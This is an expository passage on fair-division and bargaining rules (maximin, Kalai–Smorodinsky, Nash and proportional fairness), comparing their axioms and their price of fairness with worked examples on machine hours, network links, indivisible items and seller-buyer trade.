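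Leximin seems the better of the two for a planner dividing a single budget, because waste harms someone in that division, whereas a failure of monotonicity appears only when the planner compares two problems. Monotonicity matters more if the budget grows every year and the agents must agree to each increase.

### Indivisible goods

Proportional fairness avoids waste, but sometimes no proportionally fair allocation exists. Nicosia and colleagues show this with an example in which the selected items are indivisible and must fit within a capacity of 1, and each agent's utility is the total size of its selected items. Agent 1 has an item of size 1 and another of size *e*, and agent 2 has one item of size 2*e*. For small *e*, the only efficient outcomes are (1, 0) and (*e*, 2*e*).

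Let *e* be 0.01. The outcome (1, 0) cannot be proportionally fair because agent 2 gets nothing. But (0.01, 0.02) is not proportionally fair either, because moving from it to (1, 0) would raise agent 1's utility by 9,900% and lower agent 2's by only 100%. Maximin, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and maximising the Nash product all select (0.01, 0.02), because the lowest utility, the lowest share of an agent's ideal utility and the Nash product are all zero at (1, 0).

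No proportionally fair outcome exists here because, with two agents, such an outcome must give each at least half its ideal utility. Agent 1's ideal is 1, and the only outcome that gives it at least 1/2 leaves agent 2 with nothing. A larger *e* would not help, because (*e*, 2*e*) would be proportionally fair only if *e* were at least 1/2, and the two small items fit together only if *e* is at most 1/3.

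A proportionally fair outcome can still exist when items are indivisible. If agent 1 had two items of size 1/2 instead, the efficient outcomes would be (1, 0) and (1/2, 2*e*). Moving from (1/2, 2*e*) to (1, 0) raises agent 1's utility by 100% and lowers agent 2's by 100%. These changes sum to zero, so (1/2, 2*e*) is proportionally fair.

In another example, the only available outcomes are (4, 1), (1, 4) and (1.9, 1.9). The Nash product is 4 for each unequal outcome and 3.61 for the equal one, so maximizing it selects both unequal outcomes. Maximin selects (1.9, 1.9), and so does the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, since both ideal utilities are 4. None of the three outcomes is proportionally fair, because from each one there is a move whose percentage gain exceeds its percentage loss. Moving from (4, 1) to (1, 4) gives a 75% loss and a 300% gain, and the reverse move gives the same percentages. Moving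 from (1.9, 1.9) to (4, 1) gives a 111% gain and a 47% loss.

This set is symmetric, since swapping the agents leaves it unchanged. Nicosia and colleagues prove that a proportionally fair outcome in such a set must give everyone the same utility and have the largest total utility. The utilities must be equal because, if two of them differed, swapping them would make the ratios of new to old utility a number and its reciprocal, which add up to more than 2. The only outcome with equal utilities is (1.9, 1.9), but its total is 3.8 and the other two outcomes each total 5, so no proportionally fair outcome exists.

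Replacing (1.9, 1.9) with (*x*, *x*) shows how the rules part as the equal outcome improves.

| Value of *x* | Maximin and Kalai–Smorodinsky | Largest Nash product | Proportionally fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | (*x*, *x*) | (4, 1) and (1, 4) | None |
| Between 2 and 2.5 | (*x*, *x*) | (*x*, *x*) | None |
| Between 2.5 and 4 | (*x*, *x*) | (*x*, *x*) | (*x*, *x*) |

In the middle row, all the rules that give an answer agree, and each agent gets at least half its ideal. There is still no proportionally fair outcome, because switching to (4, 1) would raise one agent's utility by a larger percentage than it would lower the other's.

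Lotteries remove the difficulty. A coin toss between (4, 1) and (1, 4) gives each agent an expected utility of 2.5. No lottery has an expected total above 5, so (2.5, 2.5) is proportionally fair. Maximin and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also choose it. Maximin applied to final outcomes instead of expected utilities would still choose (1.9, 1.9), because the toss leaves one agent with only 1.

If lotteries are not acceptable, a planner can check whether a proportionally fair outcome exists by finding the outcome with the largest Nash product and applying the percentage test to it. If different outcomes tie for the largest product, none is proportionally fair, since a proportionally fair outcome has a strictly larger product than any other. Finding the candidate can be slow. Nicosia and colleagues note that recognising a fair outcome in their problem is NP-hard under all three rules, so no known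 method is fast on every large case. When the sizes are whole numbers and the capacity is modest, a computer can list all efficient outcomes by recording which total sizes each agent's items can reach.

### What symmetry means without convexity

The axioms behind the Nash product take on a different meaning when a planner uses it as a fallback. Xu and Yoshihara note that Nash's symmetry axiom combines two requirements for symmetric sets of outcomes. Anonymity means that if a rule chooses an outcome, it also chooses the one with the agents' utilities swapped. Equality means that the rule chooses only outcomes where everyone's utility is the same.

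In a convex set the Nash product has a single maximiser. If the set is also symmetric, anonymity implies equality, because swapping the agents must leave that outcome unchanged. When several outcomes can tie, a rule can satisfy anonymity without equality. For example, choosing both (4, 1) and (1, 4) treats the agents alike, although either outcome gives one agent four times as much as the other.

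Xu and Yoshihara give axioms that uniquely identify each rule on sets that have free disposal but need not be convex. They use the egalitarian solution, Kalai's equal-gains rule, in place of maximin.

| Rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Scale invariance | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | Full | Anonymity | Yes | Yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Weak | Equality | Yes | Only if the ideal point stays the same |
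| Egalitarian | Weak | Equality | No | Yes |

Anonymity and scale invariance together explain why the choice depends on the product of utilities. For example, the outcomes (3, 12) and (9, 4) both have a product of 36. Multiplying agent 2's utility by 3/4 turns them into (3, 9) and (9, 3), which are mirror images. If these are the only efficient outcomes, anonymity requires choosing both, and scale invariance then requires choosing both in the original units too. Any two outcomes with equal positive products can be rescaled into mirror images in this way.

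Requiring equality can waste utility. If the efficient outcomes are (4, 1) and (1, 4) and free disposal holds, the best equal outcome is (1, 1), which wastes 3 units that one of the agents could have had. If the efficient outcomes are instead (1, 0) and (0.01, 0.02), the equal-shares version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each agent 1% of its ideal, for utilities of (0.01, 0.0002). Agent 2 loses 99% of what it could have had, and agent 1 gains nothing.

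Without free disposal, the equalising rules may have no answer. If (4, 1) and (1, 4) are the only outcomes, neither gives equal utilities or equal shares. Xu and Yoshihara therefore say that both rules need restating for sets with finitely many outcomes. Nicosia and colleagues instead maximise the smallest utility or share among the efficient outcomes. This always gives an answer when the set is finite, but the answer may not be unique, and in this example both outcomes qualify. Leximin doesn't break the tie, because the sorted utilities are (1, 4) in both cases.

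Ties in the Nash product are just as hard to break. Xu and Yoshihara discuss a set whose efficient outcomes are (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4), all with a product of 36. They propose the equitable Nash solution, which selects the tied outcome with the highest minimum share of the ideal utilities, here 9 and 12. The minimum shares are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/3, so it selects (6, 6).

Conley and Wilkie proposed a different method in 1996. It starts from the Nash solution that the agents would reach if they could use lotteries over the tied outcomes, which here is (6, 8), and moves back towards the disagreement point until it reaches a feasible outcome. This gives (4.5, 6), which is only weakly efficient because agent 1 could get 6 without agent 2 getting less.

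The equitable Nash solution does not waste utility, but it violates independence. Suppose (3, 12) is removed. Agent 2's ideal utility falls from 12 to 6, and the minimum share becomes 2/3 for both (6, 6) and (9, 4), so removing an outcome that the rule had not chosen turns a single answer into a tie.

Requiring a rule to always give one answer does not make independence easier to keep. Xu and Yoshihara report a theorem by Qin, Tan and Wong (2017) on rules for two agents. Only two rules always make a single choice that gives both agents something, satisfy scale invariance and independence, and give equal utilities when the agents divide a fixed total. Both maximise the Nash product, but one settles every tie in favour of agent 1 and the other in favour of agent 2.

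## When the three rules agree

The three rules give three different answers in the machine-hours example, but changing agent 1's work can make any two of them agree, or all three. In the table, agent 2 still gets 1 unit of utility per hour and can use all 100 hours. In the last two rows, agent 1's work becomes less valuable after 25 hours.

| Agent 1's work | Maximin | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Proportional fairness |
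|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 3 units | (75, 75) | (85.7, 71.4) | (120, 60) |
| 33⅓ hours at 3 units | (75, 75) | (75, 75) | (100, 66.7) |
| 100 hours at 3 units | (75, 75) | (150, 50) | (150, 50) |
| 25 hours at 3 units, then 75 at ½ | (75, 75) | (77.9, 69.2) | (75, 75) |
| 25 hours at 3 units, then 50 at ½ | (75, 75) | (75, 75) | (75, 75) |

Maximin gives (75, 75) in every row because agent 1's first 25 hours are always worth 3 units each. The other two rules also depend on the value of further hours. Three conditions explain the pattern, and they apply to any feasible set, convex or not. If the disagreement point is not zero, they apply to gains instead of utilities.

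### Equal ideal utilities

If every agent has the same ideal utility *m*, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule maximises the smallest ratio uᵢ/*m*. Dividing every utility by the same constant does not change which outcome has the highest minimum, so the rule coincides with maximin. With 33⅓ hours of work at 3 units per hour, agent 1 has an ideal utility of 100, the same as agent 2.

Agents often have equal ideal utilities when they value the same items equally. In one version of the problem that Nicosia and colleagues study, two agents pick items from a common pool, and each agent's utility is the total size of the items it gets. Each agent could take alone any set of items that the other could, so their ideals are equal.

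The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if agent 1 had only 20 hours of work and agent 2 only 70, both could finish everything. All three rules would then choose the ideal point, (60, 70), provided maximin's ties are broken in favour of efficiency.

### Equal utilities and the largest total

Suppose an outcome gives each of *n* agents the same utility *c*. If the agents switch to another outcome u, agent *i*'s percentage change is (uᵢ − *c*)/*c*. All the denominators are the same, so the changes add up to

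(u₁ + … + uₙ − *nc*)/*c*

Suppose an outcome gives each of *n* people the same utility *c* > 0. If we move to another feasible outcome, the proportional changes in their utilities add up to the change in total utility divided by *c*. The original outcome is therefore proportionally fair if and only if no feasible outcome has a total above *nc*, that is, if and only if it is a utilitarian optimum. It is then also the maximin outcome, because any other outcome that gave everyone at least *c* would have a larger total.

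In the original example, moving an hour from agent 2 to agent 1 at (75, 75) raises the total by 2, so the outcome is not proportionally fair. If agent 1's later hours are worth only half a unit each, moving an hour to agent 1 lowers the total by half a unit, and moving an hour to agent 2 lowers it by 2. The outcome then has the largest total and is proportionally fair.

The three rules can also agree at unequal utilities, which the condition does not cover. Nicosia and colleagues give an example with indivisible items that must fit within a capacity of 1. Agent 1 has four items of size 0.25, and agent 2 has four items of size 0.01. The only efficient outcomes are (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.04). All three rules choose (0.75, 0.04), although the utilities are unequal and their total is lower than in (1, 0). This outcome passes the percentage test because switching to (1, 0) would raise agent 1's utility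 by a third but reduce agent 2's to zero.

### Equal shares and the largest sum of shares

Where the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule equalises the ratios, each agent gets the same share *t* of its ideal utility mᵢ. Its percentage change on switching to u is then (uᵢ/mᵢ − *t*)/*t*, and the changes add up to

(u₁/m₁ + … + uₙ/mₙ − *nt*)/*t*

The outcome is therefore proportionally fair exactly when it also maximises the sum of each person's utility divided by their ideal utility. Nakamura (2025), in *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills*, calls the rule that maximises this sum relative utilitarianism.

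In the original example, the shares add up to 1.43 at the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome and 1.6 at the proportionally fair outcome, (120, 60), so the two rules differ. Each hour moved to agent 1 adds 1/40 to its share and takes only 1/100 from agent 2's. If agent 1 could use all 100 hours, each hour moved would add 1/100 to its share and take 1/100 from agent 2's. The shares would then add up to 1 at every efficient outcome, and both rules would choose (150, 50).

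The same happens whenever the frontier is straight, meaning that the feasible outcomes are those whose shares add up to at most 1. With *n* agents, equal shares of 1/*n* have the largest possible sum, so both rules give each agent 1/*n* of its ideal. This is why both gave every agent 34 units in the problem with a budget of 102. Maximin equalises utilities instead, so it agrees with them only if the ideals are equal.

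Rachmilevitch notes that on a straight frontier, every two-agent rule that satisfies weak efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance gives each agent half its ideal. Dividing each agent's utility by its ideal makes the problem symmetric, so symmetry and weak efficiency require both normalized utilities to equal one half. Kalai–Smorodinsky and proportional fairness therefore differ only in how they respond to bends in the frontier.

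Kalai–Smorodinsky and proportional fairness can also agree when the utility frontier has a bend. Suppose 100 hours are available and each agent can use at most 60, with agent 1 getting 3 units of utility an hour and agent 2 getting 1. Both rules give each agent 50 hours, and so five sixths of its ideal, for utilities of (150, 50). Maximin gives agent 2 all 60 hours it can use and agent 1 the other 40, for utilities of (120, 60).

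### Symmetric problems

All three rules agree when the feasible set is convex and symmetric, meaning that swapping the agents leaves it unchanged. If we take an outcome with the largest total utility and average it over every way of reassigning its utilities among the agents, the result is feasible, has the same total and gives everyone the same utility. It is therefore both proportionally fair and the maximin outcome. Symmetry makes the agents' ideals equal, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects it too.

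For example, if two agents each get a utility of √*h* from *h* hours, all three rules give each agent 50 of 100 available hours. Each agent's utility is then 7.07, and the total of 14.1 is the largest possible.

Without convexity, the averaging step fails, and there may be no proportionally fair outcome, as in the earlier example with (4, 1), (1, 4) and (1.9, 1.9). If one exists, it still has equal utilities and the largest total, by Nicosia and colleagues' result for symmetric problems, so all three rules choose it.

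The three rules can agree even when the feasible set is asymmetric. In the last row of the opening table, (100, 25) is feasible but (25, 100) is not. All three rules still choose (75, 75), because the ideals are equal and the equal outcome has the largest total.

### One family on two scales

The α-fair family connects the three rules. Applied to raw utilities, as in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021), it moves from the utilitarian sum through proportional fairness towards maximin as α increases. Rachmilevitch describes a version, introduced by the economist Joel Sobel in 2001, that applies the same formulas to utilities divided by their ideals. This version starts at relative utilitarianism, also passes through proportional fairness at α = 1, and tends to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which is maximin applied to these normalized utilities.

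| α | Utilities when the formula uses raw utilities | Utilities when it uses shares of the ideals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (120, 60) | (120, 60) |
| 2 | (109.8, 63.4) | (116.2, 61.3) |
| 5 | (88.0, 70.7) | (97.4, 67.5) |
| 10 | (81.3, 72.9) | (91.4, 69.5) |
| Limit as α grows | (75, 75) | (85.7, 71.4) |

Dividing by the ideals changes the units, which changes the agents' weights except at α = 1, where the two versions coincide. When α is above 1, agents with higher ideals get more weight. At α = 2, agent 1's term counts 1.2 times as much as agent 2's, so agent 1 does better in the right-hand column.

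Dividing each utility by its ideal value also weakens the scale-invariance argument for proportional fairness (α = 1), because every α then gives a scale-invariant rule. Independence of irrelevant alternatives does single out α = 1, because for every other α the outcome depends on ideal utilities that the agents may never reach.

Nakamura connects relative utilitarianism and the Kalai–Smorodinsky objective in another way, by maximising a weighted average of the mean share and the smallest share, and considers such mixtures easier to interpret than a product of utilities. On a straight stretch of frontier, however, a small change in the weights can move the allocation from one end to the other. In the machine-hours example, each hour that agent 1 gets beyond 28.6 raises the mean share by 0.0075 and lowers the smallest share by 0.01. Agent 1 therefore gets all 40 hours if the mean's weight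 is above 4/7, and only 28.6 if it is below. The α-fair rules move gradually between the same two outcomes as α changes.

### Outcomes between the rules

Rachmilevitch has also shown that, for two agents, the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions are the only scale-invariant compromises between certain simpler rules.

One of these simpler rules is the equal-loss rule, which makes each agent fall short of its ideal by the same amount. In the machine-hours example it gives (90, 70), a loss of 30 for each, while equal gains give (75, 75). Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, proves that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only scale-invariant rule that always gives each agent at least the smaller of its equal-gain and equal-loss utilities. When the utilities are rescaled so that the ideals are equal, equal gains and equal losses lead to the same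 outcome, which is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. Any rule that meets the condition must choose this outcome, and scale invariance means it must choose the corresponding outcome in the original units.

In *Fairness, Efficiency, and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, Rachmilevitch (2011) proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that always puts each agent's utility between its values at the egalitarian and utilitarian outcomes. In a convex problem, the Nash solution is the proportionally fair outcome. The proof rescales utilities so that the egalitarian and utilitarian outcomes coincide. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, shows that such a rescaling exists for any number of agents. The rescaling gives every agent a utility of 1 at the Nash outcome, as in Nash's uniqueness proof.

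Conversely, an outcome that is both equal and utilitarian in some units is proportionally fair in those units, and therefore in all units. Garrabrant points out that the outcome must be equal, not just maximin. Suppose agent A's utility is at most 1 whatever the others get, and the utilities of B and C satisfy b² + c² ≤ 1. If we choose units that make A's maximum tiny, A is the worst-off in almost every outcome, so almost any division between B and C maximises the lowest utility. For any efficient division that gives both B and C some utility, we can also choose their units to make it utilitarian.

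Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, combines these bounds for two-agent rules that are scale-invariant and continuous. Continuity means that small changes in the problem never make the rule's choice jump. Such a rule always gives each agent at least the smallest of its utilitarian, equal-gain and equal-loss utilities if and only if it always gives each agent at least the smaller of its Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky utilities. In the machine-hours example, the first condition lets agent 1 have as little as 75 in the original units. Scale invariance requires the condition to hold in all units, which raises the minimum to 85.7.

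The normalised α-fair rules stay within these limits exactly when α is at least 1. When α is below 1, an agent can get less than half its ideal. If agent 1 had 60 hours of work, relative utilitarianism (α = 0) would give it all 60 and leave agent 2 with 40% of its ideal. Proportional fairness would give each agent 50 hours.

A rule can be efficient, symmetric and scale invariant and still choose an outcome that is not between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes. Suppose two agents share 100 hours and each gets 1 unit per hour, but agent 1 has only 75 hours of work while agent 2 can use all 100. Agent 1 gets 50 hours under the Nash solution and 42.9 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but 37.5 under a rule that Perles and Maschler proposed in 1981, which also has all three properties.

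If we require each agent to get at least the smaller of its Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky utilities, the Nash solution is the only rule that also satisfies independence, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only one that also satisfies individual monotonicity. No other axioms are needed, so choosing between the two rules again means choosing between independence and individual monotonicity.

Rachmilevitch also asks whether the Nash solution is nearer to the utilitarian or the egalitarian outcome. The egalitarian outcome equalises utilities, and the utilitarian one equalises marginal utilities, the gains from a little more of the resource. Rachmilevitch's midpoint between them equalises utility minus marginal utility. For example, two agents might share a resource of size 1 and get utilities of x^a and x^b from an amount *x*, where *a* and *b* are different numbers between 0 and 1. The Nash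 solution is then on the utilitarian side of the midpoint when *a* + *b* is below 1 and on the egalitarian side when it is above 1. However, the midpoint depends on the unit of the resource. Measuring the resource as 100 hours instead of 1 unit divides every marginal utility by 100, which moves the midpoint towards the egalitarian outcome and puts the Nash solution on the utilitarian side for all such exponents.

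With three or more agents, no scale-invariant rule always keeps each agent's utility between its egalitarian and utilitarian values, and none always meets the equal-gain and equal-loss bound. Suppose three agents share 90 hours and gain 2, 1 and 0.1 units of utility per hour, respectively. The utilitarian optimum is (180, 0, 0), and equalizing utilities gives each agent about 7.8. Proportional fairness and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both give everyone 30 hours, for utilities of (60, 30, 3). Agent 2 gets far more than its utilitarian 0 or egalitarian 7.8, because the utilitarian optimum gives all the hours to agent 1, who has the highest return, and equalizing utilities gives most of them to agent 3, who has the lowest.

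## How much total utility each rule gives up

A fair rule usually reaches a lower total utility than the utilitarian optimum. The loss in a single problem is the fraction

(largest total − total under the rule) / largest total

In the machine-hours example, the largest possible total utility is 180. Maximin gives 150, a loss of 16.7%; the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives 157.1, a loss of 12.7%; and proportional fairness gives the full 180. A rule's price of fairness is the largest loss it can cause in any problem of a given kind.

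Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, studied the total utility lost to fairness with air traffic in mind. When bad weather forces the US Federal Aviation Administration to reschedule flights, the schedule with the lowest total cost of delay can leave some airlines worse off than current practice does. Researchers had proposed many such schedules, but almost none were used, apparently for that reason. Delays were costing US passenger airlines an estimated $10 billion a year, so the extra cost of a fairer schedule mattered.

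The measure assumes that utilities can be added. That is natural for delay costs in dollars or data rates in a network, but elsewhere the measured loss depends on the units. If each of agent 1's hours counted as 1 unit instead of 3, every division that kept the machine busy would give a total utility of 100, so no rule would give up any, even though the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and proportional fairness would divide the hours exactly as before.

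### A chain of links

Suppose *L* network links, each with a capacity of 1, form a chain. One user sends data along the whole chain, and each link also has a local user of its own. Each user's utility is its rate. If the long-distance user sends at rate *x*, each local user can send at 1 − *x*, so the total is

*x* + *L*(1 − *x*) = *L* − (*L* − 1)*x*

Each unit of rate given to the long-distance user reduces every local user's rate by one unit. The utilitarian optimum therefore gives the long-distance user nothing and reaches a total of *L*.

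Maximin gives every user a rate of 1/2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does the same, because each user's ideal rate is 1. Total utility under both rules is (*L* + 1)/2, a fractional loss of (*L* − 1)/(2*L*).

Proportional fairness sets the long-distance user's rate *x* so that the percentage gains and losses from a small change cancel. A small increase *d* in *x* is a relative gain of *d*/*x* for that user and a relative loss of *d*/(1 − *x*) for each of the *L* local users. These cancel when 1/*x* = *L*/(1 − *x*), so *x* = 1/(*L* + 1). The fraction of the maximum total utility lost is then (*L* − 1)/(*L*(*L* + 1)).

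| Links | Loss under maximin and Kalai–Smorodinsky | Loss under proportional fairness | Long-distance user's rate under proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 16.7% | 0.333 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 45% | 8.2% | 0.091 |
| 100 | 49.5% | 1.0% | 0.0099 |

As the chain gets longer, maximin's loss approaches one half and proportional fairness's loss approaches zero. Proportional fairness has a small loss on long chains because it gives the long-distance user very little. With 100 links, that user gets 1% of its ideal rate, and someone who thinks distance should not matter would object. The loss depends only on total utility, so it does not reflect how that total is divided.

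### Bounds for convex problems

Bertsimas and colleagues asked how bad the loss can get in any problem with *n* agents, a compact and convex feasible set and equal ideal utilities. Their "max-min fairness" first divides each utility by its ideal and then applies leximin, so it is the leximin version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. With equal ideals it is also leximin on the utilities themselves. They proved that its loss is at most

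1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)²

and that the loss under proportional fairness is at most

1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n*

The first bound is exact for every *n*, meaning that some problem reaches it. The second is exact when *n* is a square number. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* later replaced the second bound with one that is exact for every *n*, which for two agents is (2 − √3)/4.

| Agents | Maximin and Kalai–Smorodinsky | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, exact |
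|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 25% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 36% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 30.6% | 30% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% | 46.7% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81% | 81% |

The chain of two links, which has three users, reaches both exact values for three agents.

The 11.1% for two agents can be derived as follows. Scale the utilities so that both ideals are 1, and let (*t*, *t*) be the chosen outcome. It lies on the edge of the convex set of feasible outcomes, so some line through it has the whole set on one side. This means there are weights w₁ and w₂, adding up to 1, such that w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ ≤ *t* for every feasible outcome. Since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are feasible, neither weight exceeds *t*, so both are at least 1 − *t*. The sum of utilities is largest when the agent with the smaller weight gets its ideal of 1 and that weight is 1 − *t*. The other agent then gets at most 2 − 1/*t*.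 The chosen total is 2*t* and the largest possible total is 3 − 1/*t*. Their ratio is lowest at *t* = 2/3, where it is 8/9.

Both two-agent worst cases can occur with the machine. Suppose agent 2 gets 1 unit from each of 100 hours, as before, and agent 1 has 50 hours of work at 2 units each. Maximin and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule give each agent 66.7 units, for a total of 133.3, while the optimum, (100, 50), totals 150. Proportional fairness gives each agent 50 hours and reaches the optimum. Its worst case comes when agent 1 has 73.2 hours of work at 1.37 units each. It still gives each agent 50 hours, so the utilities are (68.3, 50) and total 118.3, while the optimum, (100, 26.8), totals 126.8.

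Larger losses occur only when more agents compete for the same resource. In a chain of 10 links with one local user per link and 9 long-distance users instead of one, maximin gives all 19 users a rate of 1/10. The total is 1.9 out of a possible 10, a loss of 81%. Proportional fairness reaches the same loss only with 90 long-distance users, when it gives each of them 1/100 and each local user 1/10.

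When the ideals differ, maximin on raw utilities has no useful bound on its loss, even in convex problems. If two agents share 100 hours and get 1 and 0.01 units per hour, maximin gives each of them 0.99 units and loses 98% of the maximum total. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and proportional fairness both split the hours evenly and lose 49.5%. In a convex problem, neither can lose more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of the maximum, or half with two agents, because both give every agent at least 1/*n* of its ideal and no outcome can total more than the sum of the ideals.

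*Tight Bounds* also gives the exact limit for proportional fairness with any list of ideals. With two agents, if the smaller ideal is at most about 0.62 of the larger, the limit is

(1 − smaller ideal / larger ideal) / 2

Suppose agent 1 could use all 100 machine-hours, so the ideals are 300 and 100. The limit on the share of total utility lost is then one third. The proportionally fair outcome, (150, 50), reaches this limit because its total is 200, compared with a maximum of 300. For any number of agents, the limit is highest when one agent's ideal is much larger than all the others.

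### Comparing the rules on the same problem

A bound describes the worst problem for one rule, but another rule may lose little total utility on that problem. Nicosia and colleagues compared the total utility each rule reaches on the same problem, without assuming convexity.

Their bound for proportional fairness is again (*n* − 1)/*n*, whenever a proportionally fair outcome exists. By the earlier percentage test, no feasible outcome gives an agent more than *n* times its proportionally fair utility. The largest total over all agents is therefore at most *n* times the proportionally fair total.

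An example with indivisible items and a capacity of 1 can come arbitrarily close to this bound. Agent 1 has one item of size 1 and another of size 1/4, and three other agents have one item each of size 0.001. The capacity can hold either agent 1's large item or all four small items. The second outcome is proportionally fair, because switching to the large item would raise agent 1's utility by 300% and lower each other agent's by 100%. Its total utility is 0.253, compared with 1 for the large item, a loss of 74.7%. The loss approaches 75% as the three smallest items shrink.

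With two agents, the proportionally fair total is never below the maximin total. Let the proportionally fair utilities be *a* and *b*, with *a* ≥ *b*. Maximin gives both agents at least *b*. If it gives the poorer agent exactly *b*, the other cannot have more than *a*, because no change from a proportionally fair outcome can help one agent without hurting the other. Otherwise, maximin raises the poorer agent's utility by *e* and lowers the richer agent's by *d*. The percentage test requires *e*/*b* to be at most *d*/*a*. Since *b* is no larger than *a*, *e* is no larger than *d*, and the total cannot rise.

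The argument fails with three agents, because taking from one can help two others at once. An example is the earlier chain of two links, when the local users get 1 and 10 units of utility per unit of rate and the long-distance user gets 4.

| Rule | Long-distance user's rate | Utilities (local, long-distance, local) | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian optimum | 0 | (1, 0, 10) | 11 | 0% |
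| Maximin | 0.2 | (0.8, 0.8, 8) | 9.6 | 12.7% |
| Proportional fairness | 0.333 | (0.67, 1.33, 6.67) | 8.67 | 21.2% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5 | (0.5, 2, 5) | 7.5 | 31.8% |

Maximin cuts the long-distance user's rate to help the poorest user, and the richest user gains far more from the freed capacity than the poorest does.

Nicosia and colleagues also state that the two-agent result fails for three agents, but their printed example does not prove it. They describe (0.203, 0.503, 0.283) as the proportionally fair outcome. The first agent could replace its item of size 0.203 with another it owns of size 0.206, so this outcome is inefficient and therefore not proportionally fair. The two-link chain is convex and supports their claim without this problem.

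Even with two agents, the Kalai–Smorodinsky total can be lower or higher than the totals under both maximin and proportional fairness. In one of Nicosia and colleagues' examples with indivisible items, agent 1's ideal is 1 and agent 2's is slightly lower, say 0.94. Maximin and proportional fairness both choose (0.5, 0.5), while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses (0.51, 0.48), a total 1% lower. In another of their examples, the Kalai–Smorodinsky total is higher than both of the others. The machine example has the same two patterns with larger gaps, where agent 1 gets 3 units per hour, agent 2 gets 1, and only the amount of work changes.

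| Work for agents 1 and 2 | Maximin | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 100 hours | 140 | 133.3 | 140 |
| 100 and 60 hours | 180 | 225 | 200 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule favours the agent with the higher ideal utility. This is the agent who gets less utility from each hour in the upper row (agent 2) and the one who gets more in the lower row (agent 1).

### Indivisible items

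When the set of possible utilities isn't convex, a rule can lose nearly all the total utility even with only two agents. In an earlier example, the only efficient outcomes were (1, 0) and (0.01, 0.02). Maximin and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule choose the second and lose 97%. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a similar case in which either agent can have the whole resource, for a utility of 1, or the two can split it and each get almost no utility. Tossing a coin for the whole resource would remove the loss in that case, in expectation.

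Nicosia and colleagues regard such cases as pathological because they depend on one item that nearly fills the capacity. They limited item size and worked out how the price of fairness falls as the limit does. In their problem, a unit of capacity is worth the same to both agents, so a rule can lose utility only by leaving capacity empty. An efficient outcome always leaves less room than the largest item takes up, because otherwise any unselected item would fit, so the loss never exceeds the size of the largest item.

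The exact values are more interesting for large items. In one version each agent has its own items, and in the other both agents pick from a common pool.

| Largest item | Maximin and Kalai–Smorodinsky, own items | Proportional fairness, own items | Maximin and Kalai–Smorodinsky, common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 20–25% |
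| 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 9.1–10% |

The table has no common-pool column for proportional fairness because the rule gives up no total utility there. The figures for proportional fairness cover only problems in which a proportionally fair outcome exists.

The 75% loss in the second row arises when the agents' larger items just fail to fit together. Suppose agent 1 has items of size 0.8 and 0.02, and agent 2 has items of size 0.21 and 0.0001. Maximin and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both choose agent 2's larger item, because otherwise agent 2 would get only 0.0001. This leaves more than three quarters of the capacity empty. The loss is 72%, and it approaches 75% as the small items shrink and agent 2's larger item approaches 0.2. When no item exceeds a tenth of the capacity, this kind of loss cannot exceed 10%, and the choice among the three rules hardly affects the total.

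### A seller and its buyers

Private information is another source of loss in trade. Suppose a seller has an item that is worth nothing to them, and only the buyer knows how much the buyer values it. If the seller knew this value too, the two could trade at half of it and split the gain equally with no loss. Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms*, studied the case where the seller knows only the probabilities of the possible values. They considered only procedures that give neither side a reason to lie about its value, and measured each side's utility as its expected gain before the buyer's value is known.

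In the main example, a seller offers an item to a buyer whose value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At a fixed price *p*, the seller's expected utility is *p*(1 − *p*) and the buyer's is (1 − *p*)²/2. Any positive price reduces total utility, because a buyer who values the item at less than the price doesn't buy it. The seller does best at a price of 0.5, with an expected utility of 0.25, and the buyer does best at a price of zero, with an expected utility of 0.5.

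| Rule | Price | Seller's utility | Buyer's utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 11.1% |
| Proportional fairness (Nash) | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.281 | 6.3% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 4% |

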